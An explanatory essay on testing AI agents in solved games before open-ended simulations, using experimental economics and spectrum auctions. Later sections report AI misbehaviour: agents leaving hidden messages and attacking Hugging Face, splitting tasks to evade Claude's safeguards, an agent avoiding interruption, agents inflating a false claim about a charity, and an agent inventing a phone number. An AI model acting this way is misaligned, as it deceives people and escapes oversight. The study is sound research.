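# Testing AI agents in games with known equilibria before open-ended environments

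## What a game with a known equilibrium is, and what the staged strategy proposes

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as placing an order, sending an email or choosing a move in a game. Researchers test agents before anyone relies on them, and many of the newer tests are simulated markets in which an agent runs a business for many simulated months. When an agent scores badly on such a test, the researchers often can't tell what went wrong. One proposed remedy is to test agents first in games so small that a computer can work out the correct play exactly.

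*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents a network of 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan, and let it trade for 180 simulated days. A rule-based program that applies standard inventory formulas finished with about 211,000 yuan. Four of the agents finished with less, averaging roughly 92,000 to 148,000 over three runs. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, finished with 309,000.

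Claude Sonnet 5.5 set prices closer to the best available for the stock on its shelves than any other agent did, and it wasted the least stock. But its machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while the goods to fill them were in the warehouse, which partly explains its low average score of 103,000. The model may plan badly. The prompt may also be at fault, since the daily report gave totals for each machine and left the agent to look up individual products. Or the software around the model, which compresses old conversation history, may have removed a plan. Shi and colleagues found suggestive episodes in the transcripts. For example, one agent repeated on day 168 four impossible restocking requests that the simulator had rejected on day 163. They add that such cases illustrate behaviour "without establishing prevalence or causal effects".

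An earlier test of the same kind got somewhat further. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models of that time run a single vending machine, and every model had runs that broke down. They suspected that memory limits were the cause, but the day an agent's memory filled up had almost no correlation (0.167) with the day its sales stopped. The breakdowns usually began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived because the promised date had come, tried to stock the machine, and got an error. That error does not explain why one model went on to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime, or why another spent about 1,300 messages typing commands in a form the software could not execute.

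*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that manages what the model sees, carries out its steps and determines when the run ends. A fault in either can produce the same poor total score but needs a different fix, which is partly why a poor score is hard to diagnose.

### Two small games and their solutions

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a matrix game, two players choose simultaneously and a finite table lists all the payoffs. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats matrix games as the foundation for more complex ones. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another,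 so no player gains by changing only their own.

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example. Players A and B each either cooperate or defect, and the table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each. This is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would get 0. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by switching alone. Games in which each player gains by defecting, even though all would do better if all cooperated, are called social dilemmas.

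Repeating the game does not help players cooperate if both know which round is the last, even though a player can punish one round's defection in the next. Suppose they play ten rounds. No reward or punishment can follow round ten, so the one-shot argument applies and both defect. In round nine, both can foresee that round ten will bring defection whatever they do now. Cooperating in round nine therefore earns no later reward, and both defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Two players who follow it collect 10 points each over the ten rounds, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each.

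Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies A's previous move. A earns 30 points by cooperating throughout, but 32 by defecting only in the tenth and last round, when B can no longer retaliate. If B expects this, B can earn 30 points by defecting from round nine onwards, compared with 27 from tit-for-tat. But then A does better to defect from round eight, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in each earlier round. This assumes that each player cares only about points and expects the other to reason the same way. The argument does not apply when nobody knows which round is the last, and researchers dispute whether equilibrium is the right standard of correct play.

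In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. If the coins match, the matcher wins 1 and the mismatcher loses 1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. The loser would always have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The equilibrium instead uses mixed strategies, in which players choose among actions at random with set probabilities. Here, each player shows heads half the time. Every strategy averages 0 against an opponent who does that, so neither player can gain by changing. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed.

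Now suppose the matcher has a slight habit of showing heads 60% of the time. A mismatcher who notices this shows tails in every round. The coins then differ in 60% of rounds and match in 40%, so the mismatcher wins an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 a round, and the matcher loses that amount. Against a mismatcher who flips a fair coin, the matcher still averages 0, so a tester who looked only at winnings would not notice the habit.

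Language models have habits of this sort. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played 27 games for which the researchers had computed exact equilibria. At decisions where equilibrium play is random, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times, and no model mixed its actions as the equilibrium requires. This fault only slightly hurt the models' results in those games, and one model otherwise played about as well as the equilibrium strategy.

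### Exploitability

Exploitability measures the kind of weakness that the 60% player has: how much a best-responding opponent can gain from a player's departure from equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's winnings are the other side's losses, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives it as

exploitability of σ₁ = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*

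where σ₁ is the first player's strategy, b₂(σ₁) is the average payoff that the second player earns with a best response to it, and v₂* is what the second player would average in equilibrium. In matching pennies v₂* is 0 and the best response to 60% heads earns 0.2, so the exploitability is 0.2. More generally, a player who shows heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|. That is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for someone who always shows heads.

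The formula makes sense only if v₂* is a single number. In zero-sum games it is, because every equilibrium has the same expected payoff. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) applies this fact to the choice of test games. In zero-sum games, it is also true that no strategy has a better worst case than equilibrium play. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, gives this guarantee as the reason people often regard equilibrium play as optimal.

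Published figures follow two conventions that differ by a factor of two, which can mislead readers who compare them. The OpenSpiel version scores a pair of strategies by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, then dividing by two. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) does the same. When the 60% matcher plays a mismatcher who flips a fair coin, the matcher could gain nothing by switching and the mismatcher could gain 0.2, so the pair scores 0.1. The undivided 0.2 is more natural for judging one agent, since it is what the agent stands to lose per round.

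This formula does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum, but the sum of the players' possible gains still measures distance from equilibrium. That sum is 4 for two cooperators, who could each gain 2 by defecting, and 0 for two defectors.

In the two-coin game, one line of arithmetic gives the best response, but in a large game nobody can compute it exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes freezing the agent's strategy, which leaves its opponent with an ordinary one-player problem, and training a program on that problem until it finds a good response. That response earns no more than the best one, so the result may understate how exploitable the agent is.

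### What makes a game a fixture

Programmers call the fixed background of a test a "fixture". *About fixtures*, in the manual for the Python testing tool pytest, describes it as a "defined, reliable and consistent context". Beck and Gamma, in their cookbook for JUnit, a similar tool for Java, give the example of a program that handles money. The fixture is a known set of objects: 12 Swiss francs, 14 Swiss francs and 28 US dollars. Different tests use these sums in different ways and check the results.

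A fixture game is a small game with fixed rules and a computed solution, used as a controlled test of an agent. As with a software test fixture, the conditions stay the same from one run to the next, so a change in the result points to a change in the agent (or to chance). A broken setup also counts separately from a failed test. If a fixture cannot be built, pytest reports an error because the test never ran; it reports a failure only when the test ran and the answer was wrong. Similarly, if a game's harness cannot read the agent's reply, a careful tester records an error rather than recording a defection as the agent's move.

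The analogy is loose in other respects. In Beck and Gamma's example, the expected answer, 26 francs, is part of the test, not the fixture, whereas a game used as a fixture includes its answer. Ordinary software should also return the same result every time, while a mixed strategy can be detected only over many rounds. Even 60 heads in 100 flips is only two standard errors from the result expected of a fair coin. The fixture must also include the opponent, because an agent faces a different test when it plays against a fair coin, a best-responding program or a copy of itself.

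Sinishaw and colleagues built a suite of games and stored the equilibria of each as benchmarks. They searched every cell of each payoff table for equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, and used a standard algorithm to compute mixed equilibria, in which players randomize. They also rotated the action labels, because a model that always picks the first option listed would otherwise appear to coordinate with a copy of itself.

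An open-ended environment, by contrast, has many possible actions and goals and no computed correct play. In AutoVend, an agent chooses among 1,372 products for 20 sites without seeing what customers want. The rule-based program's 211,000 yuan is a baseline and is not claimed to be the best possible result. *Business Arena* (2026) simulates a cross-border trading business and adds competitors with hidden intentions, as well as costs and demand that keep changing.

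The border between games with known equilibria and open-ended environments is not perfectly sharp. Negotiation, unlike mathematics or computer code, has "no intrinsic verifier" (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *TERMS-Bench* therefore specifies the other negotiator's hidden type, policy and payoffs in advance. The agent still has to haggle over many turns, but the environment can check its play against those specifications.

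### The staged strategy, weak and strong

The staged strategy is to test agents in games with known equilibria before testing them in open-ended environments. It has a weak and a strong form, and an objection that refutes the strong form may not refute the weak one.

The weak form of the strategy uses games as an early check. Testers run an agent through matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and other games, and note where it departs from the computed equilibrium. They then run the vending simulation regardless of the results. If the agent does badly there, testers can use their notes to help decide where to look for the cause.

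The strong form of the strategy requires an agent to pass the games first, which can mean either of two things. A laboratory may decline to run richer tests, such as the vending simulation, until the agent has passed. Or it may run them earlier but give the scores no weight until then.

Suppose an agent shows heads 60% of the time and also turns 40,000 yuan into 300,000 in the vending simulation. A tester who holds the weak view reports both results and may also check whether the agent's prices are as predictable as its coin choices. A tester who holds the strong view sets the vending result aside until someone has addressed the agent's play in the coin game. Only the second tester needs a pass mark, such as exploitability below 0.1, and a reason to think that any agent fit to run the machines would meet it. Neither tester has to believe that passing is sufficient, since an agent that played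 both games flawlessly would still have to be tested in the vending simulation.

*Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the critics' view of the trade-off between simple and rich tests. Results from classic games are fairly easy to classify as cooperative or uncooperative, but hard to generalise to complex settings. Results from complex scenarios are hard to interpret, and it is difficult in them to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely reasons well. How much each side of the trade-off matters depends on what one requires of a test, and the dispute over the staged strategy is largely about three standards.

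**Attributability** is how well a tester can trace a failure to one cause, such as the model, the prompt, the harness or the opponent. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in its own first release, the software that read the models' replies sometimes used a default move, which the benchmark mistakenly recorded as the model's choice.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is said to measure. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) asked whether a model told to play a self-interested seller was actually seeking profit. In a small trial with an open model, the seller earned less when the prompt pushed it harder to seek profit (33.8 units, compared with 57.5), so they did not consider it established that the model was playing the role.

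**Ecological validity** is the degree to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the setting of interest. A test lacks it if an agent that does well under clean, stable conditions does poorly when information is missing, signals are noisy and the rules change over time. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, studied agents under such complications and found that different models sometimes had trouble with different complications.

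## The case for testing agents in solved games first

The most developed case for starting with small, solved situations comes from economics, where the subjects were people. Economists had a problem much like that of a researcher with disappointing results from a vending simulation. When a real market behaved oddly, the theory of markets might be wrong, or buyers might want the goods more than anyone had supposed. Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, explains why data from real markets rarely show which explanation is right. Supply and demand depend on preferences that nobody can observe directly, and inferring them from prices requires assumptions about as hard to test as the theory itself.

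Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002, got round this by running small markets in which he chose the traders' preferences himself.

### Induced values

Smith's method, which he set out in 1976 under the name of induced value theory, uses payments to give people known preferences. The experimenter invents a good with no use at all, tells each buyer privately what a unit of it is worth, and pays the buyer that amount in cash for every unit the buyer acquires. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, derived what follows. Suppose a buyer who acquires q units receives R(q) from the experimenter and pays the market price p for each unit. The buyer's profit is R(q) − pq. Nobody knows how much the buyer enjoys money, but as long as more is better, the quantity that gives the most profit is also the one the buyer likes best. That quantity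 satisfies

R′(q) = p

where R′(q) is the extra payment for one more unit. The buyer's unobservable taste for money has dropped out. If the experimenter pays $5 for a first unit, $4 for a second and $2 for a third, the buyer should purchase two units at a price of $3. Adding up such quantities over all buyers gives the demand curve for the whole market.

Guala gives an example in which each trader can exchange one unit:

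| Traders | Value or cost of one unit, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 buyers | 35 |
| 20 buyers | 15 |
| 20 sellers | 10 |
| 10 sellers | 30 |

The market clears at a price of 15. At that price, all 20 low-cost sellers want to sell and the 10 high-value buyers want to buy. The other buyers are indifferent, so 10 of them can take the remaining units. At a price of 14, 30 buyers would compete for 20 units, and at 16 only 10 buyers would be left. The 20 trades produce a total gain of 10 × (35 − 10) + 10 × (15 − 10) = 300 tokens, the most any set of trades can produce.

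Now suppose the 20 low-value buyers deal with the low-cost sellers and the 10 high-value buyers deal with the high-cost ones. Everyone trades and can make a profit, but each trade gains only 5 tokens, for a total of 150. The experimenter knows that this market wasted half the possible gain, but an outsider who saw only the prices and the number of sales might well think it was doing better than the other one.

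The method works only under certain conditions, which Smith called precepts and developed over several papers, including *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Guala lists five, including nonsatiation and saliency. Nonsatiation means that a subject choosing between two otherwise identical options picks the one that pays more. Saliency means that better outcomes in the experiment earn more money, so a flat fee for turning up is not enough.

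Dominance means the rewards outweigh what the subject dislikes about taking part. Smith conceded that following an auction and working out bids can be tiresome, and that the experimenter can't observe how tiresome each person finds it. He therefore paid traders a commission of five cents on each exchange, on top of their profit. Privacy means subjects know only their own payoffs. People who can see what others earn may act out of envy or generosity. Smith offered these four precepts as sufficient conditions for control, and thought that only evidence could show whether they held.

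The fifth precept, parallelism, is that what experimenters find about people and markets in the laboratory also applies elsewhere when other relevant conditions are similar. Smith took the idea from the astronomer Harlow Shapley, who had remarked that the same physical laws seem to hold everywhere. Meteorologists, for example, can't experiment on the climate, but they can rely on the physics of gases, which others have tested in small vessels.

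This is a weaker claim than it may sound. A critic can always answer that conditions outside are not alike, and Smith agreed that only further tests could establish how far a regularity extends. But he asked the critic for evidence too. Without data suggesting that people behave differently outside the laboratory, he wrote, the complaint is "pure speculation". (Steven Levitt and John List later argued that there were good reasons to expect such differences in experiments on generosity and fairness.)

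Smith was also not persuaded by the complaint that laboratory markets are unrealistic. Physicists tested relativity by observing stars near the edge of the sun during a total eclipse, and nobody objected that eclipses are unusual. An experiment should suit its purpose, and the best one for choosing between two theories may need conditions that rarely occur in nature.

### Why failure in a simple case counts

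Because Smith knew his subjects' preferences, he could test a prediction by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had derived, under simple assumptions, that when demand keeps rising, the actual price always stays below the price that would clear the market. Smith ran two such markets, with 27 and 47 subjects, and raised demand by giving the buyers new values between trading periods. The traders knew only their own values and the bids, offers and sales they heard.

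In the first three periods, prices mostly behaved as Arrow's analysis required. But in the last period in which demand rose, only one sale in the first market and three of thirteen in the second took place below the clearing price. Smith thought traders had got used to rising prices, so sellers asked for more and buyers accepted. He could detect the overshoot because he knew the clearing price, which was $3.00 in one market and $3.125 in the other. An economist watching a real market with growing demand would have seen only the expected rise in prices.

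The experimental economist Charles Plott drew a wider conclusion from failures of this kind in *Dimensions of Parallelism* (1986). He imagines that one person applies a general theory of markets to a complicated industry, and someone else then shows that the theory is unreliable in a simple laboratory market. A general theory should hold in that market too, so the theory is not reliable in general. If it can handle very complex situations, Plott asks, "why can't it be reliable in the simple situations?" Its defender now has to explain why it should work in the industry when it failed in the laboratory.

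Plott had used this argument in practice. In the 1970s, American railroads lobbied for a rule requiring barge companies to publish their rates, saying it would increase competition and protect small barge owners. A sceptical official commissioned an experiment, and Plott and a colleague modelled a laboratory market on the grain trade along part of the Mississippi. Each unit represented half a tow (a string of barges), and each trading period represented two weeks. Sellers posted prices in two sessions, and traders negotiated by telephone in two others. Posting led to higher prices, less efficient trade and lower profits for small sellers, the reverse of what the railroads had predicted. The official asked the railroads to explain the result, and the lobbying died down.

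Four sessions are weak evidence about the real industry on the Mississippi, but they were enough to shift the burden of proof, as Plott intended. He also took care to match the industry's costs, demand and relative company sizes, because the railroads could have blamed the result on any visible difference. This makes the argument harder to use for testing AI agents in matching pennies, which looks nothing like the work people want them to do.

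### From theories to agents

Another, bigger problem is that Plott's argument is about theories, not agents. A theory of all markets must logically cover small markets. But an agent that shows heads too often in matching pennies could still be good at stocking vending machines.

The argument therefore applies to agents only if the small game requires some ability and the rich task requires at least as much of it. If that is true, an agent that fails the game will probably have trouble with the task.

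Sometimes it is easy to believe that an agent that fails in a solved game will also fail in an open-ended environment. Suppose an agent is playing matching pennies and wins when the two coins differ. Its opponent has shown heads fifty times in a row, but the agent still shows heads half the time. It would be surprising if this agent reliably noticed that a rival shop cuts its prices every Friday, since that pattern is harder to see and there is more to distract from it.

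In other cases the premise is doubtful. Nothing in the vending simulation obviously requires random choice, so an inability to randomise may not hurt an agent's performance there. Plott argues in *Policy and the Use of Laboratory Experimental Methodology in Economics* that people learn about theory from simple cases and then take that theory, which may be no more than a hunch, to complex ones. A tester who wants to learn about vending from coin games needs at least a hunch about which abilities both require.

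Developers sometimes supply the missing premise by advertising their agent as a general strategic reasoner, a claim that covers small games. If the agent then plays those games badly, Plott's argument applies directly, and the developer has to explain why customers should trust the agent with something harder.

### The spectrum auctions

The best-known example of economists moving from small tests to a large, expensive application is the sale of American radio licences in the 1990s. Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the power to auction licences in 1993, and the early sales included licences for personal communication systems (PCS), such as pagers and mobile phones. Similar sales had gone badly in other countries. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, recount that New Zealand sold licences to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, with no minimum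 price. A student won a licence for a small-town television station by bidding $5, and paid nothing because nobody else had bid.

The American sale was far more complicated, and its full rules ran to more than 130 pages. The FCC divided the country into 51 large trading areas and 492 smaller ones, and many companies wanted licences for neighbouring areas. The FCC eventually auctioned all the licences in a sale at once. Companies bid in rounds, saw one another's bids after each round, and continued until nobody made a new bid on any licence.

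Game theory could not settle all of these rules. Open bidding lets companies learn from their rivals' bids, which makes them less afraid of overpaying, but it also makes collusion easier. Theorists could identify both effects but not say which was larger. No one had a model of the whole auction either.

Plott worked on the design from autumn 1993 to autumn 1994. According to the 2017 reprint of *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, the FCC had already decided to hold auctions, what to sell and when by the time the experiments began, so the experiments dealt mainly with the rules and how to implement them. Companies had also hired consultants, who argued for whatever rules suited their clients. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott 1997) describes experimental work first on the broad rules, then on the software, and finally on the management of the live auctions.

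The laboratory auctions used induced values, meaning that the experimenters told each subject what the licences were worth to that subject, and so could work out who ought to win. Suppose bidder A values Chicago at 50 and Minneapolis at 30, but values the pair at 100 because one network could serve both. Bidder B values Chicago at 60, and bidder C values Minneapolis at 35. The efficient result gives both licences to A, for a total value of 100. But A must bid more for Chicago than it is worth alone, and risks winning only that one. If A gives up, B and C win, and the total is 95. The experimenters could record that the auction had achieved 95% of the possible value, whereas in a real auction nobody outside the companies would know that anything had gone wrong.

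Some of the faults they found were in the rules. In one design, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one was left. Subjects tended to stay in to push up the price for a competitor, although they risked winning something they did not want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when bidders could see that their rivals were still in. Plott knew of no theory that explained why. Hiding this information helped, but he warned that bidders in the same room might still learn who had left from the click of a key or the blink of a screen.

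A bidder's consultant later described something similar at one of the first real auctions. Guala quotes his account of companies that pretended to place bids to hide that they already held the highest one. The pretence was easy to detect because almost everyone who really bid asked for a written confirmation, and an assistant had to walk across the room in public view to get it. In round 18 the FCC began offering confirmations to everyone, but this only partly worked because staff folded the sheet differently for a real bid.

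The laboratory auctions also showed that the effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and on how the software implemented them. Plott's group therefore had to test whole sets of rules together, and repeat the tests whenever something important changed.

To test the software, the group first had Caltech undergraduates bid in mock auctions, using induced values and the FCC's actual program. The researchers then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction, for example by withdrawing and then bidding again, and to keep diaries of what happened. The researchers also fed the data from the mock auctions into a second program, which repeated all the FCC program's calculations. When they found problems, they could work backwards to find the cause.

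Plott then sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the first auction, in July 1994. The experiments had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee knew it could safely change the pace. Researchers also compared the live auction with laboratory auctions they had built to resemble it, and prices followed similar paths in both. Since the laboratory prices were efficient, the researchers argued the real ones probably were too.

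That inference is reasonable but not very strong, because the researchers had to guess many of the real companies' valuations for the comparison. Other evidence also supports it. Similar licences sold for similar prices, and companies resold few of them in the following years. The seven auctions held from 1994 to 1996 raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from the experiments. The theorists John McMillan and Preston McAfee gave most of the credit to game theory. Alexandrova and Northcott think Plott's account better explains why the designers were justified in choosing their rules. Nobody ran the same auction without laboratory tests, so there is no direct comparison. The designers also missed some bidding tactics that experimenters already knew about. *FCC Auction Design*, a post on the blog Knowledge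 Problem, describes David Porter and Vernon Smith's review of tactics that surprised the FCC, such as retaliatory bids and bids that raised the price more than necessary. Porter and Smith point out that laboratory subjects had used these tactics many times.

### What a small test can establish

Guala distinguishes economists who run experiments to test a theory from those who run them to build an institution that works. The first group regards unexpected behaviour as evidence against the theory, while the second asks what would have to change for people to behave as the design requires. The spectrum auctions belong mainly to the second tradition. In Guala's view, economic rationality is fragile, and market designers have to create conditions that preserve it.

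The laboratory results carried over in large part because the FCC used the software and rules that the students had tested. Smith's condition that circumstances be alike held partly because people had made them alike. Guala (2009), in *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, calls market design applied science under the most favourable conditions, because designers can make the outside world resemble the laboratory. A company that deploys an AI agent inside its own ordering system can do the same by keeping the prompt, tools and message formats it used in testing. It has much less control if the agent negotiates with strangers.

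In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth, who helped redesign the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals, compared market design to building bridges. Simple physics explains a good deal about a bridge, but engineers also have to understand metal fatigue, soil and wind. Roth saw experiments and computer simulations as ways to study similar complications in markets, alongside theory.

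Plott claimed less than either of them. He compared policy experiments to a pianist's practice before a concert, and said he was uncomfortable with the idea of "external validity", the degree to which results hold outside the experiment. He argued that each policy decision is a unique event, so someone always has to judge whether the experiment was relevant.

The auctions also differ from tests of AI agents in what is being tested. Plott's group was testing the auction, and paid the bidders to make their aims predictable. Someone who gives an AI agent a small game already understands the game and is testing the player. Smith intended his precepts for market experiments. Guala thinks they lose much of their appeal when an experiment studies the subjects' own preferences, since there is little point in inducing the behaviour being tested.

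Supporters of the staged strategy have a fairly good answer to this. A tester does not need to know what an AI agent wants, if it wants anything. The tester instructs it to earn as many points as possible and checks whether it does. An agent that falls short has failed to do what the tester asked, whatever the reason, and the tester can use the known solution to measure how far short it fell. This answer works for tests of competence, but it does not help a tester who wants to conclude that an agent is selfish or kind.

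### The version for AI agents

Machine-learning researchers used small diagnostic tests before language-model agents became common. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built simple grid worlds, each posing one safety problem. In one, an agent could press a button to stop anyone from interrupting it. The agent received a visible reward, while a separate score it could not see recorded whether it had behaved as the designers intended. The researchers regarded the worlds as minimal checks, reasoning that a system that is unsafe in such a simple place is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, which is Plott's argument with the additional premise about agents included.

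*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband et al., 2019), or bsuite, applies a similar approach to general abilities. Each of its small experiments focuses on an ability such as memory or exploration, and researchers can gradually increase the difficulty to find where an agent begins to fail.

For today's agents, the most obvious attraction of solved games is exact scoring. Many open-ended tests use a second language model to grade the agent's work, which adds the grader's mistakes to the agent's. A solved game doesn't need a grader, because the tester can compare the agent's score with the best possible one. Suppose an agent plays the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, and the tester has told it how its opponent plays. The best possible score is 32, as in the earlier example. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for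 a total of 14. The tester knows that the agent lost 18 points and can see from the moves where it lost them.

The tester can then change only the opponent. Against a program that always defects, the best possible score is 10, and the agent that always defects earns it. A tester who had run only this second game would have seen perfect play. The two games together suggest that the agent is not adapting to its opponent. Smith used the same method when he kept traders' values fixed and changed the market rules, or kept the rules and changed the values.

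Small games are also short enough to repeat many times. To have a 90% chance of detecting that an agent shows heads 60% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 260 independent choices, each of which is one short reply. AutoVend takes so much longer that Shi and colleagues ran each agent only three times. Three runs can reveal a very large difference between agents, but they give a poor estimate of how often an agent makes a particular mistake.

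Quick tests matter even more when causes interact, as the auction rules did. Suppose a tester suspects the wording of the prompt, the order of the two options and how the harness stores earlier moves. With two versions of each, there are eight combinations, and 260 choices for each combination comes to 2,080 short replies. A tester who changed one thing at a time from a single starting point would need only four of these combinations, but could miss a prompt that helps with one harness and hurts with the other. Running all eight would reveal it. In AutoVend, 260 runs of 180 days for each of the eight combinations would mean simulating more than a thousand years of vending.

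## The case against starting with games

Repeating a small game thousands of times is useful only if the failure a tester worries about can occur in it. Some critics of the staged strategy think the most dangerous failures can't occur in such games, and want testing to begin in realistic settings with many agents. Others distrust elaborate simulations almost as much as games, and would rather measure specific traits, such as whether an agent keeps promises.

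### What a payoff table leaves out

A player of the prisoner's dilemma cooperates by picking the option called "cooperate", but outside the game cooperation usually takes time and some skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list five features of real social dilemmas that matrix games leave out. Real dilemmas unfold over time. Cooperation describes a whole course of conduct and may not show in a single act. People can cooperate to different degrees. They can often see what the other side is starting to do before they commit. They know only part of what is going on around them.

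To find out whether these omissions matter, the researchers built two simple video games, each played by two learning programs. In Gathering, the players collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing, but it can leave the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a catch pays more if both wolves are nearby. The researchers treated frequent firing as defection in Gathering and hunting alone as defection in Wolfpack.

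Leibo and colleagues then reduced each game to a payoff table. They trained some programs in conditions that encouraged cooperation and others in conditions that encouraged defection, matched them in every combination, and averaged the scores. Both games produced tables with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, though some settings of Wolfpack produced other social dilemmas. A researcher who had only the prisoner's dilemma tables would expect similar behaviour in both games.

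Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They explain that defecting in Gathering means hitting a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples, while cooperating in Wolfpack means hunting together, which is harder to learn than hunting alone. Larger networks helped agents learn the harder behavior. A payoff table can't represent this effect because it doesn't include how hard each choice is to carry out.

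This is good evidence that two situations with the same kind of payoffs can produce opposite behaviour, but weaker evidence about today's agents. The programs began with no knowledge and learned over millions of steps of trial and error, so the result is about which behaviour is easier to learn. A language model has already learned a great deal before it plays. The difficulty of carrying out a decision still matters, because an agent in a vending simulation can have a sound plan for restocking and fail to follow it.

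The experiment also gives some support to starting with small games. Leibo and colleagues varied two other features of the programs, how much they valued future rewards and how much past experience they stored, and each had the same effect in both games. They accept that a simpler model is better when it leads to the same conclusions. Gathering is also fairly small, with two players and 1,000 steps. A tester could keep the staged strategy and add a game like Gathering between the prisoner's dilemma and the vending simulation.

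### Failures that need a group

The better argument for starting with realism is that agents can be safe individually but unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read customers' records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if the first passes the records to the second. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that some pairs of agents are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system.

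Two agents that are each safe when tested separately can be unsafe together, so separate tests can't guarantee that a group will be safe. The proof of this doesn't show how common such pairs are. It is also a problem for critics of starting with games, because a group that is safe in a realistic simulation may become unsafe when another agent joins.

Actual incidents suggest that the problem is more than theoretical. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents OpenAI was testing found a way to leave messages for one another, shared techniques, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. In another incident, a hacking group got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anderson complains that developers'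 published safety reports on new models contain hardly any tests of groups of agents. But he thinks OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Testing agents individually might have revealed that tendency, though not how it spread.

Groups of agents can also go wrong without being attacked. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, where 27 agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as reducing global poverty. The agents built a website for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded the reply as evidence of the tool's value and repeated this in later messages. Eventually they told people that Heifer was using the tool to check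 more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A one-shot matrix game ends before agents can repeat and exaggerate a false claim in this way.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in the arrangement they will work in and letting them interact for many rounds. Soto's *The need for multi-agent experiments* (2024) called for experiments that approximate the deployment of AI across a whole society. The reasoning is that the future depends on both what agents are like and how they interact, and that safety researchers have mostly studied the agents. Armies have used war games for more than a century because theory alone predicts conflicts poorly. The main worry about multi-agent experiments is that they will be short and simple compared with a real society, and researchers may have no way to check whether the results carry over.

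Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) make the most radical version of the case in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*. They want simulations in which agents reshape their environment, invent new tasks and develop their own norms, and they call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced". That makes sense for studying how societies develop, but it is less helpful to a tester, who needs to know what counts as failure. If simulated traders abandon money for barter and trade falls by half, they may be incompetent, or they may be responding sensibly to a badly designed currency. Chen and colleagues themselves list evaluating unexpected behaviour as an unsolved problem.

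Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, make a more moderate case for realism. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but it made up a phone number for Apple's review process. They argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, and this is certainly true of solved games. But they concede that trials like theirs are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank agents, and they recommend using such trials to complement benchmarks.

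### How much realism group failures need

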